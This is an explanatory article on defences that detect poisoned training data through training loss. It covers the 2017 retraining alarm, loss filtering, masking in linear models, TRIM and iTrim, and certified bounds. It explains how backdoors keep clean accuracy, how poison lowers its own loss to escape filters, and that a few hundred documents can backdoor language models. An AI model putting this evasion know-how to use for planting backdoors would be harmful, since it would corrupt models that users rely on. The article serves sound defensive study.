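# Detecting poisoned training data from the training loss

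## What training loss is and why poisoned data might show in it

Data poisoning is the addition or alteration of training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because developers rarely write all their training data themselves. They gather it from the public web, contractors or the users of a running service, and some of the people who supply it may be hostile. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists attacks outside the laboratory. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier. Someone also submitted many near-copies from one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, so that the service would misclassify the whole family.

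Defenders can look for poison in the training examples, the model's internal activations, or the finished model's behaviour. Some defences instead use the training loss, a number that the training program computes anyway. They flag examples whose loss is unusually high or low, or changes in an unusual way during training.

### The loss of a single example

Training loss, for one example, is a number saying how badly the model's current prediction fits that example. Take a classifier that sorts images into classes. For each image it outputs one probability per class, and the probabilities sum to 1. Developers usually score this output with cross-entropy loss, which depends only on p, the probability the model gives to the example's label:

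loss = −ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.105 if p is 0.9, 0.693 if p is 0.5, and 4.61 if p is 0.01. It falls to zero only as p approaches 1, and it has no upper limit, so a confident error produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one. Xu, in *Deep Learning*, a lecture from Georgia Tech, gives the example of a three-class model that assigns a picture of a cat a probability of 0.13 for "cat" and 0.87 for "car". The loss is −ln 0.13, or about 2.04. This is higher than the loss of an untrained model that gives each class a probability of about a third, which is about 1.1 on every picture.

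The label in this formula is whatever the dataset contains, right or wrong. Suppose an attacker labels a picture of a dog "cat". A good model will give "cat" a low probability, perhaps 0.01, which makes the loss 4.61. A high loss can therefore mean that the model is wrong about the picture or that the label is wrong. For a language model, the "label" is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss of a whole document is usually the average of −ln p over its tokens.

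Training lowers the average loss in small steps. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes each step as two passes over a batch, a small group of examples. In the forward pass, the program computes the model's prediction and loss for each example, then combines the losses. In the backward pass, it calculates how each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) affects the combined loss and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. An epoch uses every training example once, so with 1,000 examples and batches of 50, it takes 20 steps. Training often lasts many epochs. An example's loss trajectory is the list of its losses at successive points in training.

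A training step that lowers the average loss can still raise the loss on a particular example, because examples push the weights in different directions. Under cross-entropy, how strongly an example affects the weights depends on the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives its label. The gap is 0.99 when that probability is 0.01, and only 0.1 when it is 0.9. Badly fitted examples therefore influence training strongly until the model fits them well, after which they have little further effect.

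### Kinds of poison, and who controls what

Some attackers want to make the model worse in general. In an early demonstration that NIST describes, researchers added words from legitimate mail to training examples of spam, and the resulting filter rejected more legitimate mail. Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. NIST classifies targeted poisoning separately, as an attack that changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.

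Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal a drop in general performance but not a backdoor. Researchers therefore report two figures for backdoors. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and the clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy close to normal, so a developer who tests only on ordinary inputs has no reason to suspect it. This is why it is worth searching the training data itself.

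Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are wrong (dirty-label) or look right (clean-label). A picture of a dog with a black square in the corner and the label "cat" is dirty-label poison. For clean-label poison, NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit program files to a shared platform but cannot choose their labels, because antivirus tools assign them. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, though the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a 2023 attack that succeeded with very few. The survey also notes that checking for wrong labels will not find clean-label poison, and recommends looking at the model's internal features or at how training unfolds, which the loss trajectory records.

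Whether a defender can use the loss depends on who runs the training. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes users who train on someone else's dataset, users who rent a training platform and users who adopt a finished model. Loss-based detection applies to the first case, where the attacker can change the data but not the model, the training schedule or the deployed system, and the defender controls all of them. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither its training data nor any record of the losses.

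The attacker controls only some of the training data, and the share that is poisoned is called the poisoning rate. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) assumes that this rate is at most a half and that the defender has a small set of trusted examples, known to be clean. Screening these examples takes effort. The attacker may also know which defence is in use and choose the poison accordingly; such an attacker is called adaptive. Li and colleagues warn that defences based on observations of existing attacks have no theoretical guarantee and may fail against adaptive attacks.

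### Two opposite expectations

One reason to expect poison to have a high loss is that a wrongly labelled example contradicts the clean examples that resemble it, which outnumber it. Most of the evidence comes from research on accidental labelling errors. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled images, and later memorised the wrong labels.

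Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a simple linear model, and the proof shows why. At the start, all examples pull on the weights about equally hard, and because most labels are right, the combined pull points towards the right answer. As the model comes to fit the clean examples, their pull fades. The pull of the mislabelled examples grows until it dominates, and the model then fits them too. Between these two stages, the mislabelled examples have visibly higher losses. Researchers who study labelling errors therefore rely on the "small-loss hypothesis", stated in *ChronoSelect* (2025), that examples whose training loss stays small are very likely to have correct labels. A defender who checks only after the model has memorised the mislabelled examples will find low losses on everything.

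Poisoned examples in a backdoor attack usually share a trigger and a target label, whereas random labelling mistakes have nothing in common. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the model as learning a shortcut from the trigger to the target label, whatever else the input contains. A trigger such as a black square in a fixed corner is much easier to recognise than a cat in any pose and any light. The loss on poisoned examples should therefore fall faster than the loss on clean ones, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) bases its defence on the observation that it does.

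Both predictions can be true of the same example at different times. Before the model learns to associate the black square with "cat", it may give that label a probability of 0.01 for the dog picture, for a loss of 4.61, which is higher than for almost any clean picture. Once it has learned the shortcut, it may give "cat" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01, which is lower than for most clean pictures. At some point in between, the example's loss is the same as that of an ordinary photograph, and a filter that uses the loss from that point won't detect it. How soon this happens will depend on how conspicuous the trigger is and how many examples share it.

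Neither prediction fits clean-label poison well. Its label matches its visible content, so its loss may not be higher than usual. Its loss may not fall faster than usual either, because the model can fit it partly from ordinary features, such as the shape of a cat in an image labelled "cat".

A more general difficulty is that clean data also contains examples with unusually high or low losses. Blurred photographs, rare breeds and accidental labelling mistakes all have high losses. Near-duplicate pictures, or a class in which every photograph carries the same watermark, can have very low ones. NIST cites a paper showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. The same paper then assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, and uses that assumption to find the poisoned examples.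 A defence that looks for fast-falling loss similarly assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than any legitimate feature.

### Four choices behind every loss-based defence

An example's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that a particular model assigns to the example's target at a particular point in training. To judge whether a loss of, say, 0.3 is suspicious, the designer of a loss-based defence has to choose which model to use, when in training to measure the loss, whether high or low values count as a warning sign, and what to compare them with.

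The obvious model for measuring loss is the target model, which is being trained on the suspect data. Getting its losses takes almost no extra computation, but the poison has influenced the model. The defender can instead train a second model to measure loss. If it is trained only on trusted examples, it won't learn the trigger, and dirty-label poison should still have a high loss. However, a model trained on a small trusted set performs poorly, and it will also give high losses to many clean examples that don't resemble that set.

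The defender can read the losses after an early epoch, at the end of training, or at many points along the way. Reading them at many points takes more storage and computing, but it avoids relying on a single reading, which might fall just as the poisoned and clean losses cross. Even within a single epoch, losses recorded during training come from slightly different models. In the 20-step example above, the weights have changed 19 times between the first batch and the last. A fair comparison therefore needs an extra forward pass over all the data with the weights fixed.

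Being wrong about whether poison has higher or lower loss than clean data does more damage than being wrong about when the difference appears. If the poison has low loss and the filter discards the examples with the highest loss, it removes clean data and keeps the poison, so the poisoning rate rises. Some designs instead flag any example whose loss behaves unlike that of clean data, but they then depend on an accurate reference for how clean data behaves.

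The simplest approach is to compare each example's loss with the rest of the dataset, for instance by flagging the 1% of examples with the highest loss. This rule flags 1% of the examples even when the whole dataset is clean. Trusted examples give a better idea of what loss is normal, provided that they are clean and resemble the rest of the data. However, training lowers the loss on the examples in the training set, and NIST describes privacy attacks that exploit this to work out whether a model was trained on a given record. A trusted example kept out of training will therefore tend to have a higher loss than a comparable clean example in the training set, and a defender who ignores this difference will misjudge what loss is normal. The seven cases that follow make these comparisons in different ways.

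### Thresholds, false positives and the rarity of poison

Most detectors give each example a suspicion score, and the defender flags every example that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean examples. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples flagged as poison.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of poison caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Google's machine-learning course explains it as the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which here means a poisoned example above a clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank clean examples above poisoned ones. In *Adversarial Benchmarks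 and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), for example, a high-loss filter had an AUROC of 0.029 or less on three tasks because the poison had lower loss than the clean data. A defender who knew this could flag low-loss examples instead and get an AUROC of at least 0.971 on those tasks.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when poison is rare, and poison can be very rare. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

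Suppose a training set of a million examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%, which would be good figures for most detectors. It flags about 237 of the poisoned examples and about 9,998 of the 999,750 clean ones, so about 2.3% of the roughly 10,235 flagged examples are poisoned. A person checking them by hand would go through about 43 examples for each poisoned one. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.024%, or one clean example in 4,200.

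How much the false flags matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. A flag that is wrong 98 times in 100 is very weak evidence against a particular contributor. Deleting everything flagged removes about 1% of the clean data and leaves 12 or 13 poisoned examples. That may be too few for an attack to work. Souly and colleagues saw no successful attack with 100 poisoned documents, although they were testing one particular backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish. However, a high-loss filter removes the unusual and difficult clean examples first, and Liu and colleagues note that the easier examples left by this kind of selection may not be varied enough for the model to do well on new data.

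## The 2017 alarm that counts high-loss examples during retraining

Some models keep training after release on data from their users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours because users had poisoned it. NIST points out that in this case, as in the attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal, the attackers created the poisoned data after the model's release and relied on its developers to keep updating it.

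Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, proposed an early loss-based defence for neural networks that collect new data and retrain on it, such as speech recognisers and audio-sensing software on phones. The defender starts with a working classifier. The attacker adds examples with false labels to the incoming data to make the classifier less accurate overall. The defence computes the classifier's loss on each example as it arrives and treats a loss above a fixed threshold as a warning.

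### How the alarm works

The defender first trains the network on an initial dataset and sets aside a labelled validation set for measuring its accuracy. The defender also chooses a loss threshold and a warning threshold. For each incoming example, the program then does the following:

1. It runs the example through the network and computes the loss.
2. If the loss exceeds the loss threshold, it adds one to a count of warnings.
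3. If the count exceeds the warning threshold, it measures the network's accuracy on the validation set.
4. If the accuracy is abnormal, it raises the alarm and stops. Otherwise it resets the count to zero and continues.

Yang and colleagues give no values for the two thresholds and do not define "abnormal", so the defender has to decide all three. Suppose that a network normally scores about 97% and the defender treats anything below 95% as abnormal. The loss threshold is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.135 for the example's label, and the warning threshold is also 2. A made-up stream of seven examples might go as follows:

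| Example | Loss | Warnings so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | No warning |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1 | Warning |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1 | No warning |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | No warning |
| 5 | 4.61 | 2 | Warning |
| 6 | 1.90 | 2 | No warning |
| 7 | 2.75 | 3 | Warning, then an accuracy check |

If the accuracy check gives 96.7%, the program clears the three warnings and moves on to example 8. If it gives 88%, the program raises the alarm. Example 6 causes no warning, although the network gives its label a probability of only 15%.

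Low losses do not reduce the count, so even a clean stream will eventually prompt an accuracy check. If a fraction f of clean examples have losses above the loss threshold and the warning threshold is W, the program measures accuracy about once every (W + 1)/f examples. If f is 1% and W is 10, it does this about once every 1,100 examples.

The alarm flags the stream as a whole without identifying the poisoned examples, and by the time it sounds the network may already have trained on them. Yang and colleagues do not say how to repair the network. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) suggests a method for models that learn a series of tasks. The defender saves the weights before each task, tests for poison after training on that task, and restores the saved weights if the test is positive.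 A defender using the 2017 alarm could similarly restore the weights from the last normal accuracy check.

### Why it costs little

Retraining already computes the loss of each example, so the loss check adds only a comparison and sometimes an addition. Measuring accuracy takes a forward pass for every validation image. A defender who measured accuracy after every new example, using all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would need 10,000 extra passes each time. If the loss check triggers one measurement per 1,100 examples, the average falls to about nine extra passes per example.

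Some older defences relied on accuracy alone. One that NIST describes, called RONI, examines training examples one at a time and excludes any that lower the model's accuracy when added. This identifies harmful examples but requires measuring accuracy separately for each one. Yang and colleagues present their alarm as an alternative that needs much less computation than periodic accuracy checks.

### The evidence from MNIST

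Yang and colleagues tested the loss check on MNIST with a small network that had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 64 hidden units and 10 outputs (one per digit). Its accuracy before any attack was 96.82%. They compared the losses from normal data with the losses from randomly selected images that had artificial labels. The smallest poisoned loss was clearly higher than the largest normal loss, even when the poisoned inputs were random noise instead of digits. For the examples they plotted, any threshold in the gap would therefore catch all the poison and produce no false positives, which is an AUROC of 1.

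This is good evidence that a loss threshold can separate the two groups on MNIST, but it is not a test of the whole alarm. Yang and colleagues do not report a detection rate, a false positive rate or how many poisoned examples arrive before the alarm sounds. They did not test it against an adaptive attacker or measure how often rare or mislabelled clean examples would cause warnings. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 but report no detection results for it. In their conclusion, they call the countermeasure "preliminary".

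The gap would probably narrow or disappear on harder data. When a classifier gets an image wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most a half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.693. The MNIST network got about 3% of images wrong, while the CIFAR-10 network, with an accuracy of 71.20%, got about 29% wrong. If a defender set the loss threshold just below 0.693 for the CIFAR-10 network and the warning threshold at 10, clean images alone would prompt an accuracy check at least once every 38 images or so. A higher loss threshold would prompt fewer checks but miss more of the poison.

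Accidental labelling errors also cause warnings. *Confident Learning* (2019) found blatant errors in the MNIST training set, which most researchers had assumed was error-free. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets. If incoming data had the same error rate and every error caused a warning, a warning threshold of 10 would lead to an accuracy check about every 300 examples. The check takes some computing time, but it usually prevents a run of ordinary labelling mistakes from setting off the alarm. Errors in the validation set matter less if the set stays the same, because they affect every measurement similarly and the defender is looking for a change.

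Genuine changes in the data, known as concept drift, are more likely to cause false alarms. Suppose a speech recogniser gains many users with an unfamiliar accent. Their recordings will have high losses at first, and as the network adapts to them, its accuracy on the older recordings in the validation set may fall. The alarm could then sound without any attack. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose by imitating drift while the real data are stable.

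In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied training methods that learn from a series of datasets and limit how far each one can move the model's weights. They proved that if an attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of these datasets, in some cases no such method can guarantee that the model converges, because the poison can be statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change in the data. Their theorem does not directly cover the 2017 alarm, but the alarm's loss check faces the same difficulty, since poisoned data and legitimate changes can both produce high losses.

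### When poison has a high loss

The loss check assumes that the network is clean when monitoring begins. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) noted in *Neural Trojans* that earlier work on attacks had made this assumption, and studied networks bought from a dishonest vendor instead. If a bought network already classifies any picture of a dog with a black square as "cat", new dog pictures with the square and the label "cat" will have low losses and cause no warnings. A dog picture with the square and the correct label will have a high loss.

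Hu and Duan describe a similar problem, which they call an "attribution dilemma". When new data change the weights a lot, the defender cannot tell whether bad data are damaging a good model or good data are repairing a damaged one. They address it by comparing two successive updates in a way that removes the influence of everything before them.

A network that starts clean may soon learn the poison during retraining. If retraining on similar examples raises the probability of a poisoned example's false label from 0.01 to 0.2, its loss falls to 1.61, which is below the threshold of 2 in the table. The number of warnings therefore has to reach the warning threshold before the network learns the poison. A higher warning threshold means fewer accuracy checks but gives the network more time to learn the poison. For data streams, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Model Dynamics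 for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* that harm can build up while test accuracy stays in its normal range, and that comparing the current model's outputs with those of an earlier version reveals the poison better than the current outputs alone.

The poison also has to contradict what the network has learned. Yang and colleagues argue that it normally will, because the attacker is trying to move the boundaries between classes, while most normal data fall well inside them. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) provide some broader support in *META-SIFT*. They started from the related premise that a model trained on the clean part of a dataset will have a high loss on the poisoned part, and tested a method based on it in twelve attack settings. Under a wide range of attacks, every example the method selected as clean was clean.

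The 2017 alarm measures each example's loss once, while the network is still changing, and compares it with a fixed threshold, whereas META-SIFT looks for the split of the dataset that makes the difference in loss as large as possible. The alarm may give no warning for clean-label poison, whose labels a clean network would also choose, or for poisoned examples whose trigger the network learns quickly enough to bring their loss below that of clean data.

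### Why a backdoor can pass the accuracy check

The alarm sounds only if the poison lowers accuracy on the validation set, and a backdoor may hardly lower it at all.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found that a backdoor can leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Their normal MNIST network was 99.5% accurate. They trained 90 backdoored versions, one for each way of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly. On images with the trigger, the attack succeeded at least 99.91% of the time. They concluded that validation testing alone was "not sufficient" to detect the attack. Results were similar for a classifier of US street signs. A backdoor triggered by a yellow square lowered average accuracy on clean images from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the network classified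 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.

Liu, Xie and Srivastava got similar results with a different kind of trigger. Their backdoors worked 99.2% of the time on average, and accuracy on normal MNIST digits was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a clean network, a difference of 20 images in 10,000. A defender who treated such a small drop as abnormal would probably also get false alarms from ordinary variation between rounds of retraining. In both studies the attacker ran the training as well as supplying poisoned data, which the setting of the 2017 alarm does not allow, but the results still show how well a backdoored network can do on a clean validation set.

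Suppose an attacker sends backdoor examples with false labels to a clean network protected by the alarm. Their losses are high at first, and the program correctly records warnings until it reaches the warning threshold. It then measures accuracy, finds 97.77% instead of the usual 97.97%, and resets the count to zero. As retraining continues and the network learns the trigger, the losses on these examples fall and the warnings stop.

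The program raises the alarm only when accuracy is abnormal, so it cannot detect any attack that frequent accuracy checks would miss. The loss check reduces the computation needed for detection and may lead to an accuracy check sooner than a fixed schedule would.

The accuracy check also depends on where the validation data come from. If many validation examples carry the same false labels as the poison, learning the poison may not lower the measured accuracy. A few bad validation images do little harm, since one image in 10,000 changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Some other defences are far more sensitive to errors in their trusted examples. Zeng and colleagues found that a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones cut the share of poison that one detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%.

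To detect backdoors, a defender could add triggered images to the validation set, but this requires knowing the trigger. The other option is to keep the high-loss examples for inspection instead of clearing the count when accuracy looks normal. This could catch backdoor examples that the accuracy check would dismiss, but it would bring back the false positives that the check is meant to filter out. If 0.5% of a stream were poisoned, 3.3% were clean but mislabelled, and all of these exceeded the loss threshold, at most about 13% of the flagged examples would be poison.

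## Discarding the worst-fitted examples in linear models

The 2017 alarm starts with a network that the defender knows to be clean. A defender who has only an outside dataset that may be partly poisoned has no such network. One option is to train a model on the whole dataset, discard the examples it fits worst, and retrain on the rest.

Researchers know most about this method in linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A linear model of house prices might have one weight for floor area and another for the number of rooms. These models are simple enough that a person can calculate by hand how a poisoned example changes the weights. When a model predicts a number, the usual loss is the squared error, so a prediction of 8 for a target of 10 has a loss of 4.

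### The loss filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, define a filter of this kind for classifiers. The defender takes four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data, clean and poisoned together.
2. Compute the loss of every example under that model.
3. In each class, discard the examples with the highest loss, for instance the top 5%.
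4. Train a new model on the remaining examples.

The filter ranks examples against each other, so it needs neither a fixed loss threshold nor any trusted examples.

Taking the same percentage from each class prevents the filter from emptying a class that is hard to fit, but the quota can be too small to remove all the poison. The Enron spam dataset of real emails has 4,137 training emails, about 30% of them spam. If an attacker added 124 poisoned emails and labelled them all as spam, they would make up about 9% of that class. A 5% quota would then leave at least 56 of them, even if the filter ranked every poisoned email above every clean one. To allow for this, *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) discards a larger share when the classes differ in size.

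### Masking

A more serious problem is that the poison changes the model used to compute the losses. Suppose the model is y = wx, with one input x and one weight w. The training data consist of nine clean points at x = 1, y = 1 and one poisoned point at x = 10, y = 0. Training on the clean points alone gives w = 1, which fits them perfectly. That model predicts 10 for the poisoned point, so that point has a squared-error loss of 100.

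The defender, however, trains on all ten points. The weight with the lowest total squared error is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x²:

w = (9 × 1 × 1 + 10 × 0) / (9 × 1² + 10²) = 9/109 ≈ 0.083

This model predicts 0.083 for the clean points, with a loss of 0.84 each, and 0.83 for the poisoned point, with a loss of only 0.68. A filter that discards the worst-fitted point therefore discards a clean one. Retraining on the other nine points lowers the weight to 8/108, or about 0.074, which is further from 1. The poisoned point now has a loss of 0.55 and the clean points have a loss of 0.86, so running the filter again discards another clean point and moves the weight further still from 1.

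Outliers can affect a fitted model so strongly that the model can no longer be used to detect them, which statisticians call masking (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017, *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*). Good data points may also look like outliers, which is called swamping. Masking can happen without an attacker. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example of 47 stars plotted by temperature and brightness, most stars follow an upward slope, but four giant stars pull the fitted line so far that it slopes downward. The giants' errors are then no larger than those of some ordinary stars.

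The giant stars and the poisoned point both have unusual inputs, which give them a strong influence on the slope. Changing w by 0.1 changes the prediction at x = 10 by 1, but the prediction at x = 1 by only 0.1. The poisoned point would be easy to find without its unusual input. If it were also at x = 1, its error would be nine times that of each clean point, and its squared loss 81 times as high, whatever value of y the attacker chose.

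The amount of clean data matters too. The table shows the effect of changing the number of clean points while the poisoned point stays at (10, 0).

| Clean points | Fitted w | Loss of each clean point | Loss of the poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.083 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.69 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 25.00 |

With more than ten clean points, the poisoned point has the highest loss, so the filter finds it. But collecting more data helps only if the poisoning rate falls. A dataset with 900 clean points and 100 poisoned ones at the same two positions gives w = 0.083 again.

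### Trimmed-loss training

To avoid masking, the defender can search for the weights and the set of clean examples together. Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in the 1980s, does this. It looks for the line with the lowest total squared error on a chosen number of examples and ignores the errors on the rest. If that number is about half the dataset, the method can withstand almost 50% outliers.

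Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted the idea to poisoned data in a defence called TRIM. The defender has to say how many examples are clean. If that number is n, TRIM works as follows:

1. Pick n examples at random and train a model on them.
2. Compute the loss of every example in the dataset, including those left out.
3. Keep the n examples with the lowest loss and train a new model on them.
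4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept examples stops changing.

Unlike the loss filter, TRIM can restore an example it discarded in an earlier round. Choosing the best-fitted examples and retraining on them never raises the loss on the kept set, and there are finitely many possible sets, so the procedure always stops. Jagielski and colleagues found that it needed a few dozen rounds at most. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) points out that the number of rounds could grow exponentially in the worst case, and proposes a faster alternative.

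TRIM may stop at the wrong answer. In the ten-point example, suppose the defender keeps nine points and starts from the poisoned fit, w = 0.083. The nine best-fitted points are the poisoned one and eight clean ones. Training on them gives w = 0.074, and the nine best-fitted points still include the poisoned one, so the procedure stops there. If it starts from w = 1 instead, the poisoned point has a loss of 100, so the procedure discards it and w stays at 1. Any start between 1/11 (about 0.091) and 1 leads to the right answer, and the poisoned fit is just below that range.

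TRIM's random start leaves out the poisoned point one time in ten. A defender could try many random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss. With 29 starts, there is a 95% chance that at least one leaves out the poisoned point. This works less well when there are more poisoned points. With 900 clean points and 100 poisoned ones, a random set of 900 usually includes about 90 of the poisoned points, and fewer than one start in a hundred leads to the right answer.

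### What the proofs guarantee

Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee for the choice of n examples to keep and weights that gives the lowest possible loss. The n clean examples are one possible choice, so the lowest loss cannot be higher than the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. If there are p poisoned examples, at least n − p of the kept examples are clean. Their total loss is no higher than that of the whole kept set, so their average loss is at most n/(n − p) times that of the clean model. With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, this factor is 1.25.

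The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the poison, but it does not cover the clean examples that the method discards. TRIM may also fail to find the best set of examples to keep. In the ten-point example, that set gives zero loss, but if TRIM gets stuck at w = 0.074, the loss is 0.86 on every clean point.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, studied almost the same procedure. Their method usually starts from a model trained on all the data, then alternates between keeping the best-fitted examples and retraining on them. They proved that in a linear model each round at least halves the distance between the current weights and the true ones, apart from a remainder caused by noise in the clean data. That remainder does not disappear even with unlimited data.

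Their proof assumes that the defender keeps a smaller share of the data than is actually clean, that the clean share is large enough, and that the attacker can change the outputs but not the inputs. It also requires every large subset of the examples to determine the weights about equally well. This last condition is meant to exclude cases like the ten-point example, where the sum of x² is 9 for the nine clean points but 108 for any nine points that include the poisoned one. The poisoned point therefore has far more influence on w than all the others together.

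All these methods need at least half of the examples to be clean. Otherwise, as Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026) explain in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, a method cannot distinguish the true pattern from one that the contamination creates. Small errors scattered over many examples can break this condition. If each example has 102 entries and 1% of all entries are wrong at random, about 64% of the examples contain at least one error, so discarding whole examples is no longer a workable defence.

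### How well TRIM worked

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three datasets of warfarin (a blood thinner) doses, loan interest rates, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each and poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. Without a defense, poisoning at a rate of 20% changed the warfarin dose recommended by one type of linear model by at least 139% for half of the patients.

TRIM kept the error on test data within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, for both of the main types of linear model tested. Older defences did much worse. On the house-price data, the attack multiplied the error of one model by 60. Huber regression, which reduces the influence of badly fitted points without discarding them, made that error about three times worse. RONI, which measures the effect of individual examples on accuracy, raised it by 18%. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds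 on this dataset compared with 15.7 seconds for RONI.

These results are much better than the ten-point example would suggest. One reason may be that the attackers had to keep every value within the normal range of the data, so no poisoned input could be ten times as large as all the clean ones. The attacks were designed to harm ordinary regression, without accounting for TRIM. In the tests, TRIM also received the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

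Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested what happens when the defender misjudges the poisoning rate. They poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error on test data rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean examples.

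iTrim, a version of TRIM, estimates the poisoning rate from the training loss. It runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the rate and records the loss on the kept examples each time. While poison remains, each increase removes some very badly fitted examples and the loss drops sharply. Once the poison has gone, further increases make little difference. The method chooses the first guess after which the loss almost stops falling. On the warfarin data poisoned at 4%, the loss dropped by several orders of magnitude between guesses of 0% and 4%, then levelled off.

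Müller and colleagues also tested iTrim on warfarin data with 2% poison, which is about as much as one average contributor supplied to the real dataset. The poison raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. In tests on 26 datasets, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%.

This estimate depends on TRIM finding the poison. In the ten-point example, the average loss with all ten points is 0.826. If TRIM removes the poisoned point, the average falls to zero, which shows clearly that one point was poisoned. If TRIM gets stuck, the average falls only to 0.823, and the defender sees no sharp drop.

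### What a limit on distance can guarantee

Another way to prevent masking is to remove examples with extreme inputs before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied defenders who set limits on which examples they accept, discard everything outside those limits, and train on the rest. They calculated how much harm any poison within the limits could do, even if the attacker knew the clean data and the defence. Their upper bound on the loss is the lowest value, over all possible weights, of

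average clean loss + r × highest loss that any accepted example could have

where r is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any given weights, poison cannot add more than the second term. Training chooses the weights with the lowest total loss, so the total after training cannot exceed this sum for any weights at all. The loss on the clean data is part of that total, so the bound applies to it as well.

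In the ten-point example, r is 1/9. If the defender accepts points with x between 0 and 10 and y between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.92. This is almost useless, because a model that always predicts 0 has a loss of 1 on the clean points. If the defender accepts x only up to 2, the bound falls to 0.31. A poisoned point at (2, 0) would lower w to 0.69, leaving each clean point with a loss of 0.09. The poisoned point itself would have a loss of 1.92, so the loss filter would now find it. A tighter limit on x reduces the harm that poison can do and makes it easier to detect from its loss.

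The bound is approximate when applied to new data. It assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on test data, and that discarding the clean examples outside the limits does not change the model much. The second assumption may fail if the limits are strict, and Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of limits that remove 30% of the data. The method also needs the clean dataset, so it is meant for assessing a defence before use. It does not cover neural networks, because the proof requires a loss function with no false minima in which training could get stuck.

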